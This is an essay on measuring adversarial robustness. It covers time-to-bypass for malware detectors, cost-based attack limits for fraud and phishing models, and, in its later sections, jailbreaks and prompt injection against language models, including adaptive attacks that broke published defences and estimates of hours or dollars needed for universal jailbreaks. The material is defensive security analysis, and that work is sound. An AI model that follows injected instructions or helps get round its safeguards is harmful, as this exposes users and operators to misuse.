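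*The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs* proposes time-to-bypass and response time as the main measures. The commenter bases this on release schedules in the software industry, where Microsoft issues routine patches on a fixed Tuesday each month and urgent ones immediately. A longer time-to-bypass makes it more likely that the next scheduled model will arrive before attackers get past the current one, and a short response time limits the damage if attackers succeed sooner. The commenter's example of a bad response concerns Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI and Microsoft that suggested insecure code. The commenter says the companies took months even to answer the people who reported this.

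The commenter asked NIST to recommend minimum response times, minimum performance requirements and continuous monitoring. The commenter also asked NIST to suggest that organisations replace models on a schedule or whenever performance drops. NIST's Playbook now lists both measures.

### Collecting the two times

To record time-to-bypass, a team needs the dates of the model's release and its first bypass. The bypass date is harder to establish. Even a good malware detector misses some files every day, so one miss can't count as a bypass. A workable definition might be a repeatable method that gets most malware past the detector. Once the team knows the method, it can search stored files for the earliest use, which may be weeks before anyone noticed.

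The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a similar measure for other kinds of security, the time until an adversary succeeds, although the OECD does not vet the entries. The entry's main example is Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Success might mean controlling every relay on a user's path or identifying a certain number of the user's contacts, and the two definitions give different times. The entry describes the measure as pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker will eventually succeed.

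An estimate of time-to-bypass also has to include the models that nobody bypasses. Suppose a company releases ten models, each for 30 days. Attackers bypass four of them after 14 days on average, and the other six last the full 30 days. Averaging only the four bypassed models gives 14 days, which is much too low because it ignores the six that lasted. A better estimate divides the total days that all ten models lasted without a bypass by the number of bypasses, which gives (4 × 14 + 6 × 30) / 4 = 59 days.

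Response time starts when the vendor learns of a bypass and should end when the repaired model is running on customers' computers. It doesn't include the time between a bypass's first use and its discovery. A vendor that takes 30 days to notice a bypass and one day to fix it has a response time of one day, but its customers were exposed for 31 days. The vendor therefore needs to record time to discovery as well.

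Monitoring, customer reports and random checks can shorten that time. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, advises every company to label a random sample of inputs carefully and compare the labels with the model's answers. If a team checks 3,000 random inputs and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up at most about 0.1% of inputs.

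### What a shorter release cycle achieves

Suppose bypasses arrive at random, with a mean of 60 days, however long the current model has been in use. The chance of at least one bypass in T days is

1 − e^(−T/60).

The chance of at least one bypass is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, in a 30-day release cycle and about 22% in a 15-day cycle. Over 30 days, the chance is the same for both cycle lengths. Two 15-day cycles fit into that period, and the chance that neither has a bypass is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one.

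This calculation assumes that attackers are no closer to success on day 29 than on day 1. If they instead needed 20 days of work on a particular model and had to start again when the company replaced it, they would get past every model kept for 30 days and none kept for 15. Faster retraining prevents bypasses only if it undoes attackers' work.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that even quarterly retraining makes attacks expire, because an attacker who practised on a copy of the old model no longer has a copy of the current one. They cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. But their argument applies mainly to attacks calculated for a particular model. Adding ordinary words to spam has worked against several generations of filters, so a filter retrained on the same kinds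 of features may well have the same weakness.

A shorter cycle can still reduce exposure, as long as each new model closes the bypass that attackers found in the last one. If the company makes no repairs between releases, the expected number of exposed days per cycle is

T − 60(1 − e^(−T/60)).

That is 6.4 days per 30-day cycle (78 days a year) and 1.7 days per 15-day cycle (42 days a year). The next table adds emergency repairs, with repair time measured from the bypass's first use.

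| Time from first use to repair | Exposed days a year, 30-day cycle | Exposed days a year, 15-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| No repair before the next release | 78 | 42 |
| 10 days | 45 | 37 |
| 2 days | 11 | 11 |

A company that can find and fix a bypass within two days gains almost nothing from releasing models twice as often. This supports the commenter's emphasis on response, although the company must also discover the bypass quickly.

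The same arithmetic can be applied to the commenter's complaint about hardening. If we ignore scheduled releases, a mean time-to-bypass of 60 days and a two-day repair give about 12 exposed days a year. Suppose hardening doubles the time-to-bypass to 120 days, but slower training lengthens each repair to five days. Exposure rises to about 15 days a year, even though the model is harder to bypass. If repairs still took two days, exposure would fall to about six. The published malware experiments don't include the figures needed to tell which case is more realistic.

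### Limits set by cost

Time-to-bypass describes a model already in use. Before release, a team can ask what an attack would cost and whether it would be worth the money. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) developed this approach for tabular data (records with separate fields, such as a payment's amount and card type).

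Write c(x, x′) for the cost of changing x into x′, and g(x) for the attacker's gain if the altered input gets through. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ will make the change only if g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ. The set of allowed alterations is therefore

A(x) = { feasible x′ : c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ }.

This definition differs from the standard one only in limiting the attacker by cost instead of distance. Kireev and colleagues also study a simpler version in which the attacker can spend the same amount on every input. Neither version requires a change to be hard to notice, since a fraudster doesn't mind if it is obvious to a person. Lowd and Meek had already used attackers' costs in 2005.

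For card fraud, Kireev and colleagues assume that it costs $0.10 to fake a different type of device, $0.20 to switch to another email domain, and about $20 to get another type of payment card on a darknet market. The fraudster gains the amount of the transaction. On a $15 purchase, a fraudster who needs only to break even can afford to change the device and email, but not the card. The model therefore has to be right for every combination of device and email, but it can rely on the card type. On a $200 purchase, all three changes cost $20.30 and leave a profit of $179.70, so the model can't rely on any of the three. If the fraudster insists on a profit of $190, the budget is only $10, which is too little for another card. An ℓp norm would be little help here, because it can't sensibly measure how close an Android phone is to an iPhone.

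Kireev and colleagues tested the approach on about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 card transactions and 300,000 home loan applications. Their simulated attacker repeatedly makes whichever change moves the model's score furthest per dollar. Against ordinary fraud models, successful attacks made an average profit of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the type of model.

They also set a useful minimum standard for hardening. A hardened model is worth having only if it is more accurate than a model without the features that the attacker can change, because a company can always make a model immune to the attacker by removing those features.

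| Task | Accuracy of ordinary model | Accuracy without changeable features | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, removing the features barely reduces accuracy, so there is no reason to harden the model. For the other two tasks, hardening could work better than removing the features, but it didn't always do so. Training the fraud model against attackers who could spend $30 per transaction reduced its accuracy so much that removing the three features would have been better.

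On the loan data, training with the same spending limit for every application gave little protection against attackers who wanted a profit. With a limit of $4,000, it could increase their profit. Training with limits that depended on the size of the loan worked better against these attackers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. When this training allowed only for attackers who wanted a profit of at least $1 million, it cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without affecting accuracy. Hardening can therefore be counterproductive, as the commenter wrote, but the cause here was a poor choice of A(x).

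The defender has to estimate the attacker's costs and gains. Underestimating the costs is safe, because the model then trains against more than real attackers can afford, though this may reduce its accuracy. Overestimating them leaves the model untrained against some attacks that real attackers can afford, and an estimate may become too high if darknet prices fall after training. The accuracies in these experiments are far below what a malware analyst would accept, so the experiments don't show how cost-based training would affect a very low false positive rate.

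Attackers have start-up costs too. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) separates the initial cost of studying a target and training a copy from the continuing cost of each attack. If finding a bypass costs $5,000 and each purchase earns $179.70, the fraudster starts to profit at the 28th purchase. If the bank repairs its model after 20 purchases, the fraudster loses money, so a fast response can deter attackers as well as limit the damage.

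A large relative increase in an attacker's costs may not be enough to deter an attack. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), evading the best hardened model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary one. An increase from $0.10 to $1.06 would deter hardly anyone, while an increase from $20 to $212 would make attacking a $200 purchase unprofitable.

An attacker's effort can also be measured in time. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns one unit to a change that a phisher can make within a day and four to one that takes several weeks. This suits phishing because half of all campaigns last less than 21 hours, according to earlier research that the paper cites. A phisher can get a free security certificate in that time but can't make a new web domain old.

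Allagan and colleagues trained four types of model on a public collection of 11,055 websites and worked out the cheapest way to get each detected phishing site past each model. The models differed in complexity, but the median cost was two units for all of them, and about 31% of the sites needed only one. More than 80% of the changes involved the same three easily altered features. They conclude that a company has to change the features or make them more expensive to fake, because a different type of model won't help. This agrees with the commenter's advice to choose features that attackers can't easily manipulate. Their proof supports a weaker conclusion, because it assumes that a given share of sites can get past every model with one cheap change, which might not be true of a model trained to give less weight to features that are cheap to change.

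Whatever limit a team sets, it also needs an attack that searches properly within it. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same loan data with two attacks, both under the same cap on the size of the change. The first could alter anything, and the researchers then discarded impossible records, such as loans whose instalments didn't match the amount borrowed, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. The second followed the instalment rule during its search and changed only what an attacker could control, and it succeeded 2,832.3 times on average. A lender that ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that its model was almost immune. Of the defences the study compared, adversarial training worked best, while clipping extreme values was unreliable.

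### Controls outside the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris want companies to separate security from robustness. They use "security" for the whole process of maintaining, checking and deploying a model, and "robustness" for the means of resisting attacks on the model itself. A company can have security without much robustness. Their main argument is the break-even calculation in the previous section, in which an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and a hardened model breaks even only if it loses no more than 0.95 points of accuracy.

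That figure assumes that all errors cost the same. The equation they print for unequal costs appears to have a term missing, but their assumptions give the largest acceptable loss of accuracy as

z = k·p·A / (1 − p + k·p),

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and k is how many times more a successful attack costs than an ordinary error. If k is 10, the hardened model can lose about 8.7 points and still break even. If k is 100, it can lose about 48. Raff and his co-authors accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and nobody can recover it. Their advice against hardening therefore depends heavily on k, which each company has to estimate for itself.

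The cost of training also matters. They estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, far above the eight to ten times that Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate. Whatever the true figure, a company that frequently retrains its model needs the extra computation each time.

Their alternative is to make attacks rarer or less useful without changing how the model learns. For evasion, they suggest:

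- asking users to register with a credit card or a security key before they can query the model;
- adding hand-written rules that are hard to get around;
- replacing the model regularly so that old attacks stop working;
- checking random predictions, and looking into customers whose behaviour makes little sense, such as a user in France who tries many pairs of languages on a translation service but never French.

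Raff, Benaroch and Farris apply this approach to eight known attacks. The Chinese tax office could have required fingerprints, or issued cryptographic keys in person, instead of relying on face recognition. A system that recognises callers by voice could accept calls only from registered phone numbers. Someone who wears a printed pattern on a hat to confuse face recognition may attract a guard's attention. These controls inconvenience honest users and take work to run, but they think that companies can judge the controls' effects more reliably than those of a hardened model.

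They don't think controls are always enough. In their cases, robust models were most useful after thieves had stolen data about a model, or when customers ran the model on their own computers, where an attacker could buy a copy and take it apart. They call robust methods one of the only workable remedies in the second situation. Many malware detectors are in that situation, including Cylance, the antivirus product that researchers bypassed with text from a game. So the most detailed published argument against hardening by default has an exception for the kind of product the commenter mainly had in mind.

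The exception doesn't mean training a model on small changes to features. Raff and his co-authors prefer defences built for a specific problem and cite a malware detector that Fleshman and co-authors described in 2019. The detector never gives a feature negative weight, so adding harmless material to a file can't lower its score. In the standard definition, A(x) would then contain every file an attacker can make by adding any amount of material to x.

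They also recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products consider using robust models. Other companies should include robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model will eventually be the easiest option if a company fixes its other weaknesses.

### Scoring the risk of a whole system

Raff and his co-authors rated each combination of attack and attacker by their own judgement. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, tried to automate this step for a particular system and attacker. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about what the model does, what the attacker can reach and how much each kind of failure would hurt. FRAME then calculates three quantities for every attack on a long list:

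- feasibility, found by multiplying the scores for everything the attack requires and rescaling the result;
- success rate, taken from published experiments on similar systems;
- impact, based on the answers about harm.

The risk score is the product of the three, multiplied by 10 and capped at 10. With a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.5, an attack scores 3.6. (The printed formula for impact falls as the harm gets worse, while the accompanying text has it rising, so the formula probably lacks a "1 −".)

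One of the six systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed ranks product reviews for an online shop. The greatest risk, with a score of 5.984, was that a seller or rival would submit many versions of a review and keep those that ranked well. Published results suggested that adversarial training would reduce this attack's success rate to 30%, which lowered its score to 1.795. The greatest risk was then an attack that slows the system down, with a score of 2.849. An owner can use these scores to see when further hardening would be less useful than fixing something else.

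The people who ran the six systems agreed with the rankings, and three specialists gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But the specialists saw FRAME's results before judging them, and nobody compared the scores with later attacks. A language model extracted the success rates from academic papers, 56% of them on computer vision. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. The specialists also pointed out that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although monitoring can stop an attack that needs many. Most importantly for the commenter's complaint, the new score after hardening doesn't include loss of accuracy. The shop's owner would see the risk fall from 5.984 to 1.795 without learning how many honest reviews the hardened model would rank wrongly.

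### Where the measures of time fall short

Time-to-bypass depends on how many attackers are trying. If one attacker would need 600 days on average to get past a detector, ten working independently would need 60 days, and a hundred would need six. A popular product can therefore have a much shorter time-to-bypass than an obscure one with the same model. The measure is more useful for comparing successive versions of one product, provided attackers' interest stays about the same.

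It also takes a long time to measure. With a mean of 60 days, a company would wait about 20 months for ten bypasses. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 35 to 125 days, which is too wide to tell whether a new training method had doubled the mean. By then the company would have replaced the model many times. Testers can attack a model before release and time themselves, but the result depends on their skill and on how closely they imitate real attackers.

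Vendors have an incentive not to search hard for bypasses, because an undiscovered bypass makes time-to-bypass seem longer. Cattell acknowledges a similar problem with efficacy guarantees, which are expensive to keep. He thinks teams that serve their own company, such as the one behind Gmail's spam filter, often maintain strict guarantees because management watches them closely. Consumers are in the weakest position, since each sees only a tiny part of a model's output and cannot audit the rest.

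Honest vendors also have trouble measuring performance. Cattell says it is extremely hard to know a spam filter's exact error rates over the last hour or day. User reports are a good substitute, but they arrive late and vary with users' moods. If only one customer is receiving a new kind of spam, total reports may look normal.

An average can hide a serious weakness. In Cattell's example, a detector catches 99.995% of all malware but only 99.0% of ransomware. If a million malicious files include 4,000 pieces of ransomware, the detector misses 50 files, 40 of which are ransomware. Under a contract that guaranteed only the overall rate, this would count as excellent performance, so Cattell wants separate figures for the groups that matter to each customer.

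A short response time doesn't help the first victim. Ransomware can lock a hospital's files within hours, so a two-day repair protects only other hospitals. The commenter mentions that patients may die if a detector misses ransomware, but still proposes measures that allow for some successful attacks. Such attacks may be unavoidable for malware, since no detector stops everything, but they are harder to accept for a self-driving car's vision system if the first failure could kill someone.

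Some models can't be repaired quickly. Cattell notes that adding one new malicious file to millions of training examples may not change the retrained model's answer. If it doesn't, the vendor has to override the model by hand. Codex's engineers would have had to remove or correct the insecure code in its training data, and neither was practical. A medical device may need new safety checks before its maker can release a new model. When repair is slow or a single failure is intolerable, the owner needs evidence before release from a worst-case test whose A(x) is based on the changes that the system's attackers have the ability and resources to make.

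## Language models: what the definition becomes

An attacker can write anything to a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, so nobody can list what an attacker might change. Testers can at least try to make such a list for a spam filter or a vision model. Researchers have therefore had to replace every part of the standard definition for language models. Some of those who worked longest on image classifiers think the problems with language models are even harder to study. Testers have begun to report how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards, much as the AI Village commenter proposed for malware detectors.

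### No right answer and no budget

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. Most research on evading its safeguards concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, that makes the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection.

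The standard definition requires f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). But a request for a poem about autumn has no single right answer y, so researchers instead describe the replies that a model must never give. If H is the set of harmful replies, the requirement becomes

f(x) is not in H, for every prompt x.

A model that refuses every request meets this requirement, just as a filter that flags every message is perfectly stable. Researchers therefore also have to check that a defended model is still useful, but no fixed test covers everything people do with a chatbot.

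A perturbation budget makes little sense for language models either, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request and rewriting every word can leave its meaning unchanged. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the more basic problem is that a jailbreak has no original to resemble. Researchers limited changes to pictures because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, but a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was. Still, counting every prompt as a valid attack goes too far. Someone who gets a model to repeat harmful text that they typed in has learned nothing, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

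| | Image or malware classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A harmful reply or an unauthorised action |
| Who decides | The true label | A person or another model acting as judge |
| What the attacker may do | Make any change in A(x) | Write anything, perhaps over several messages |
| Usual score | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
| What a defence may cost | Clean accuracy | Usefulness, for example through refusals of harmless requests |

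Some researchers think preventing jailbreaks may be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a chatbot only has to withhold certain information in every context, whereas a classifier must recognise guacamole but never mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take so many forms that it is hard to define what counts as never revealing it, or to test for that.

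### What an attack success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attacker gets what they want. In prompt injection, success can be easy to determine, for example by checking whether the model sent an unauthorised email. A jailbreak rate depends much more on who judges the replies, and both rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets.

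Suppose researchers test two models with the same 100 harmful requests, and each model complies with two of them on the first try. Model A's output is partly random, and each attempt at any request has a 2% chance of success. Model B always complies with the same two requests and never with the others. If the attacker makes k attempts at each request, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once against model A is 1 − 0.98^k.

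| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

Reporting only the first row would make the models look equally safe. The calculation for model A also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, so a real attacker could do better.

Suppose a single model gives 100 replies. It refuses in 70, gives real help with something harmful in 10, and goes along with the request but writes nothing useful in the other 20. A crude judge that counts every reply except a refusal as a success would report a success rate of 30%, while a careful expert would report 10%.

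Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. If it recognises six of the ten harmful replies and wrongly flags two of the useless ones, the measured rate is 8%. The developer might then use the same judge as a filter that blocks whatever it flags. The measured rate falls to zero, although four harmful replies in every hundred still reach the attacker. Rando and colleagues warn about both crude judges and filters that resemble the judge. They add that non-experts also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

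### The record on images

Researchers who defended image classifiers had a true label for each image, a limit on how much an attacker could change the image, and an efficient way to search for damaging changes, but many of their defences still failed. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented this record as a warning to people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

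Carlini's example was a defence that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier was right on 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. An attack should lower accuracy, but when he ran the one in the defenders' code, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested because the search was going in the wrong direction. He changed one character to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

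Carlini acknowledged that this was a single anecdote, so he also looked at the best work. In 2020, when AutoAttack came out, the top robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising in a straight line. On that trend they would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk, but they levelled off. By his count, researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on the problem. He conceded that they might have chosen too hard a problem, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

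Carlini thought language models might be easier to defend, because text allows far fewer possible inputs than images do. He worried more about testing. He said he could find out in two days whether a defence for images worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

### Defences that had faced only old attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had usually relied on fixed lists of old attacks, or on general-purpose searches that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence and used much more computing power. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

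In two cases, the fixed attacks from a standard test had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The original researchers had made the mistake of testing only against fixed attacks, much as a vendor might test a malware detector only on last year's files.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario. Automated attacks work better than human ones against image classifiers, but skilled people still often outperform them against language models. This makes thorough testing expensive, and the result depends on whom the tester can recruit.

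The study is a limited guide to real products. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, while companies often use several together. They also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips isn't secure. The AI Village commenter instead assumed that every model is eventually broken and that its owner should try to delay this.

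Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, and that another decade of research may produce little meaningful progress. Companies make this worse by updating their models without saying so, which prevents others from repeating a test.

Rando and colleagues also consider the objections that researchers may have moved from toy problems to real ones, which were bound to be messier, and that newer models seem harder to attack. They accept that average behaviour may have improved, but see barely any progress in the worst case. They want researchers to state in each paper whether they are investigating a real threat or a scientific question. For scientific questions, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the ℓp budget. They therefore defend the standard definition as a research tool, while agreeing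 with its critics that it isn't a sufficient test of security.

Carlini and Tramèr helped write both papers, so the papers and the talk largely reflect one group's views. The forecast of a wasted decade depends on those views, but the measured failures of the 12 defences don't.

### Hours and dollars to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found one for every system they have examined. The time needed varies enormously, and Davies gave several comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work.

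| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and the comparison in the top row shows why. The testers broke the earlier model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. The fortyfold difference depends on what attackers already knew as well as on the strength of the safeguards. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer fixed the model.

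The institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. A company can also protect one subject and neglect the rest, so a single jailbreak time for a whole model can mislead. Testing of a more recent model, GPT-5.5, gave a similar figure for a different subject, cybersecurity. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

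The non-profit FAR.AI instead estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Its researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and tried several hundred thousand prompts on four models. The estimate assumes that the attacker has this toolkit. If each candidate jailbreak cost $2 to test and one in 29 worked, for example, the average cost would be $58.

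FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gave that estimate for Grok 4.5. In cybersecurity alone, an attacker could find a jailbreak for $24. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the other low estimate, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

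This doesn't contradict the UK institute's finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, while the institute's experts can spend hours inventing a new attack. For some models, FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A cost of $14,000 would stop a curious teenager but not a well-funded group, and the attacker's gain matters as much as the cost, as it did for card fraud.

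FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard, a set of known attacks that a leading model should withstand. Passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, and Carlini and colleagues likewise treated resistance to small changes to pictures as a minimum. Developers can prepare for any published set of attacks, which is the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed. FAR.AI holds some attacks back and plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

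### The malware analyst's measures return

These figures resemble time-to-bypass, but the UK institute counts hours of expert work under test conditions, so it can produce a figure before a model is released instead of waiting for real attackers.

However, the figure depends heavily on who does the testing and what they can see. For its work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. An outsider has none of this and would probably need longer, but many outsiders try to break a popular chatbot at once, and only one has to succeed.

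Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, a widely used AI chip. That figure measures effort and doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. The company planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people report. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyber abuse with every launch since February 2026, partly by using jailbreaks from its automated searches. This is similar to a malware-detection vendor adding the latest evasions to the next month's training data.

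Some repairs are now fast. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In 2022, the commenter had complained that people who reported problems with Codex waited months for a reply. However, CAISI's attack, like some by Microsoft's red team, relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly. A jailbreak may be harder to fix. After the institute broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version, and a response time is not very informative unless someone has confirmed that the repair works.

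Security teams also have long-established rules for reporting software flaws privately and giving the vendor time to fix them. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how to adapt these rules to AI safeguards.

Fast repair does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An anti-malware vendor can send an update to its customers' computers, but an attacker who has downloaded a language model can keep the old version indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Only protection built in before release can help, and the UK institute reports limited progress on that.

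Language models also face the conflict between resisting attacks and remaining useful. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions is like a malware detector that flags harmless files. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, with safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals. This doesn't show that safeguards leave usefulness intact, because Astra also differs from Sol in other ways. Measuring the safeguards' effect on usefulness would require comparing Astra with the same model without them.

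### Assuming that prompt injection succeeds

Some official advice on prompt injection is that designers should plan for successful attacks. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues for this on its behalf in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Engineers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, by making the database treat whatever is entered in the form as data. This is possible because a database handles commands and data differently.

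A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, whether that text came from its operator or from a stranger's email. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to its operator's instructions or by marking outside material as data. But David C thinks they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

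He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. His main advice is to limit those privileges with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't make payments from a company's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

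This approach brings back the words "for every" from the standard definition, but applies them to the whole system. Let f(x) be the action the model requests after reading x, let g be the fixed control that allows or blocks it, and let S be the set of actions the designer can tolerate. The requirement is

g(f(x)) is in S, for every x.

If the control works, the guarantee holds even when an attacker has taken over the model completely, and it doesn't require defining a distance between prompts. But it covers only what the control can check. The email assistant can't pay anyone, but it might still give its user a false summary of the message.

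These restrictions make an assistant less useful to its owner, because it can't open a shared file or reply after reading outside mail. David C accepts that some risk will remain, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate that risk. He also recommends logging what the model does. Attackers will probably need several attempts, and failed requests to use a tool may expose them early, much as repeated queries exposed the attackers in Eykholt and colleagues' experiments on images.

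NIST's report on adversarial machine learning similarly suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material, and limit what the model can then do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris had recommended controls outside older models mainly because they considered hardening a poor investment. The reason is more basic for prompt injection, since nobody knows how to harden a language model well enough to do without such controls.

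### Reliability without an attacker

The framework definition, steady performance in varied circumstances, carries over to language models much more easily. A tester can ask questions that have definite answers, vary the circumstances and count the mistakes, without imitating an attacker.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times.

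They compare the chance that a single answer is right with the chance that several answers are all right. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer, so its score for consistency is 33%. For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the scores of the four questions, which gives the chance that 16 answers are all right.

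The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged only 85.8% on whole families, where GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on families. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

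Most of the drop from 97% to 86% is due to the stricter scoring. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 93.8% consistency on single questions, and four independent questions at that level would give 77% for a family, close to its actual 80.5%. The variants were hardly harder than the originals, with average consistency differing by at most 4.5 points among the 12 best models. By the framework definition, these models are therefore fairly robust to rewording, but they are less suitable for work in which every answer has to be right.

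The figures don't show how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Refusals also count as failures, which lowers the scores of some Anthropic models. A score of 100% isn't a realistic human standard either, since people answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. Nobody tested how consistently people answer across repeats and variants.

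Models can perform well on average across variants of a question and still often fail on one variant, which an attacker can choose to send. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three variants produced 11 in 324. The failure rate for the whole family is about 21%, but an attacker who sent only the difficult variant would succeed 72% of the time.
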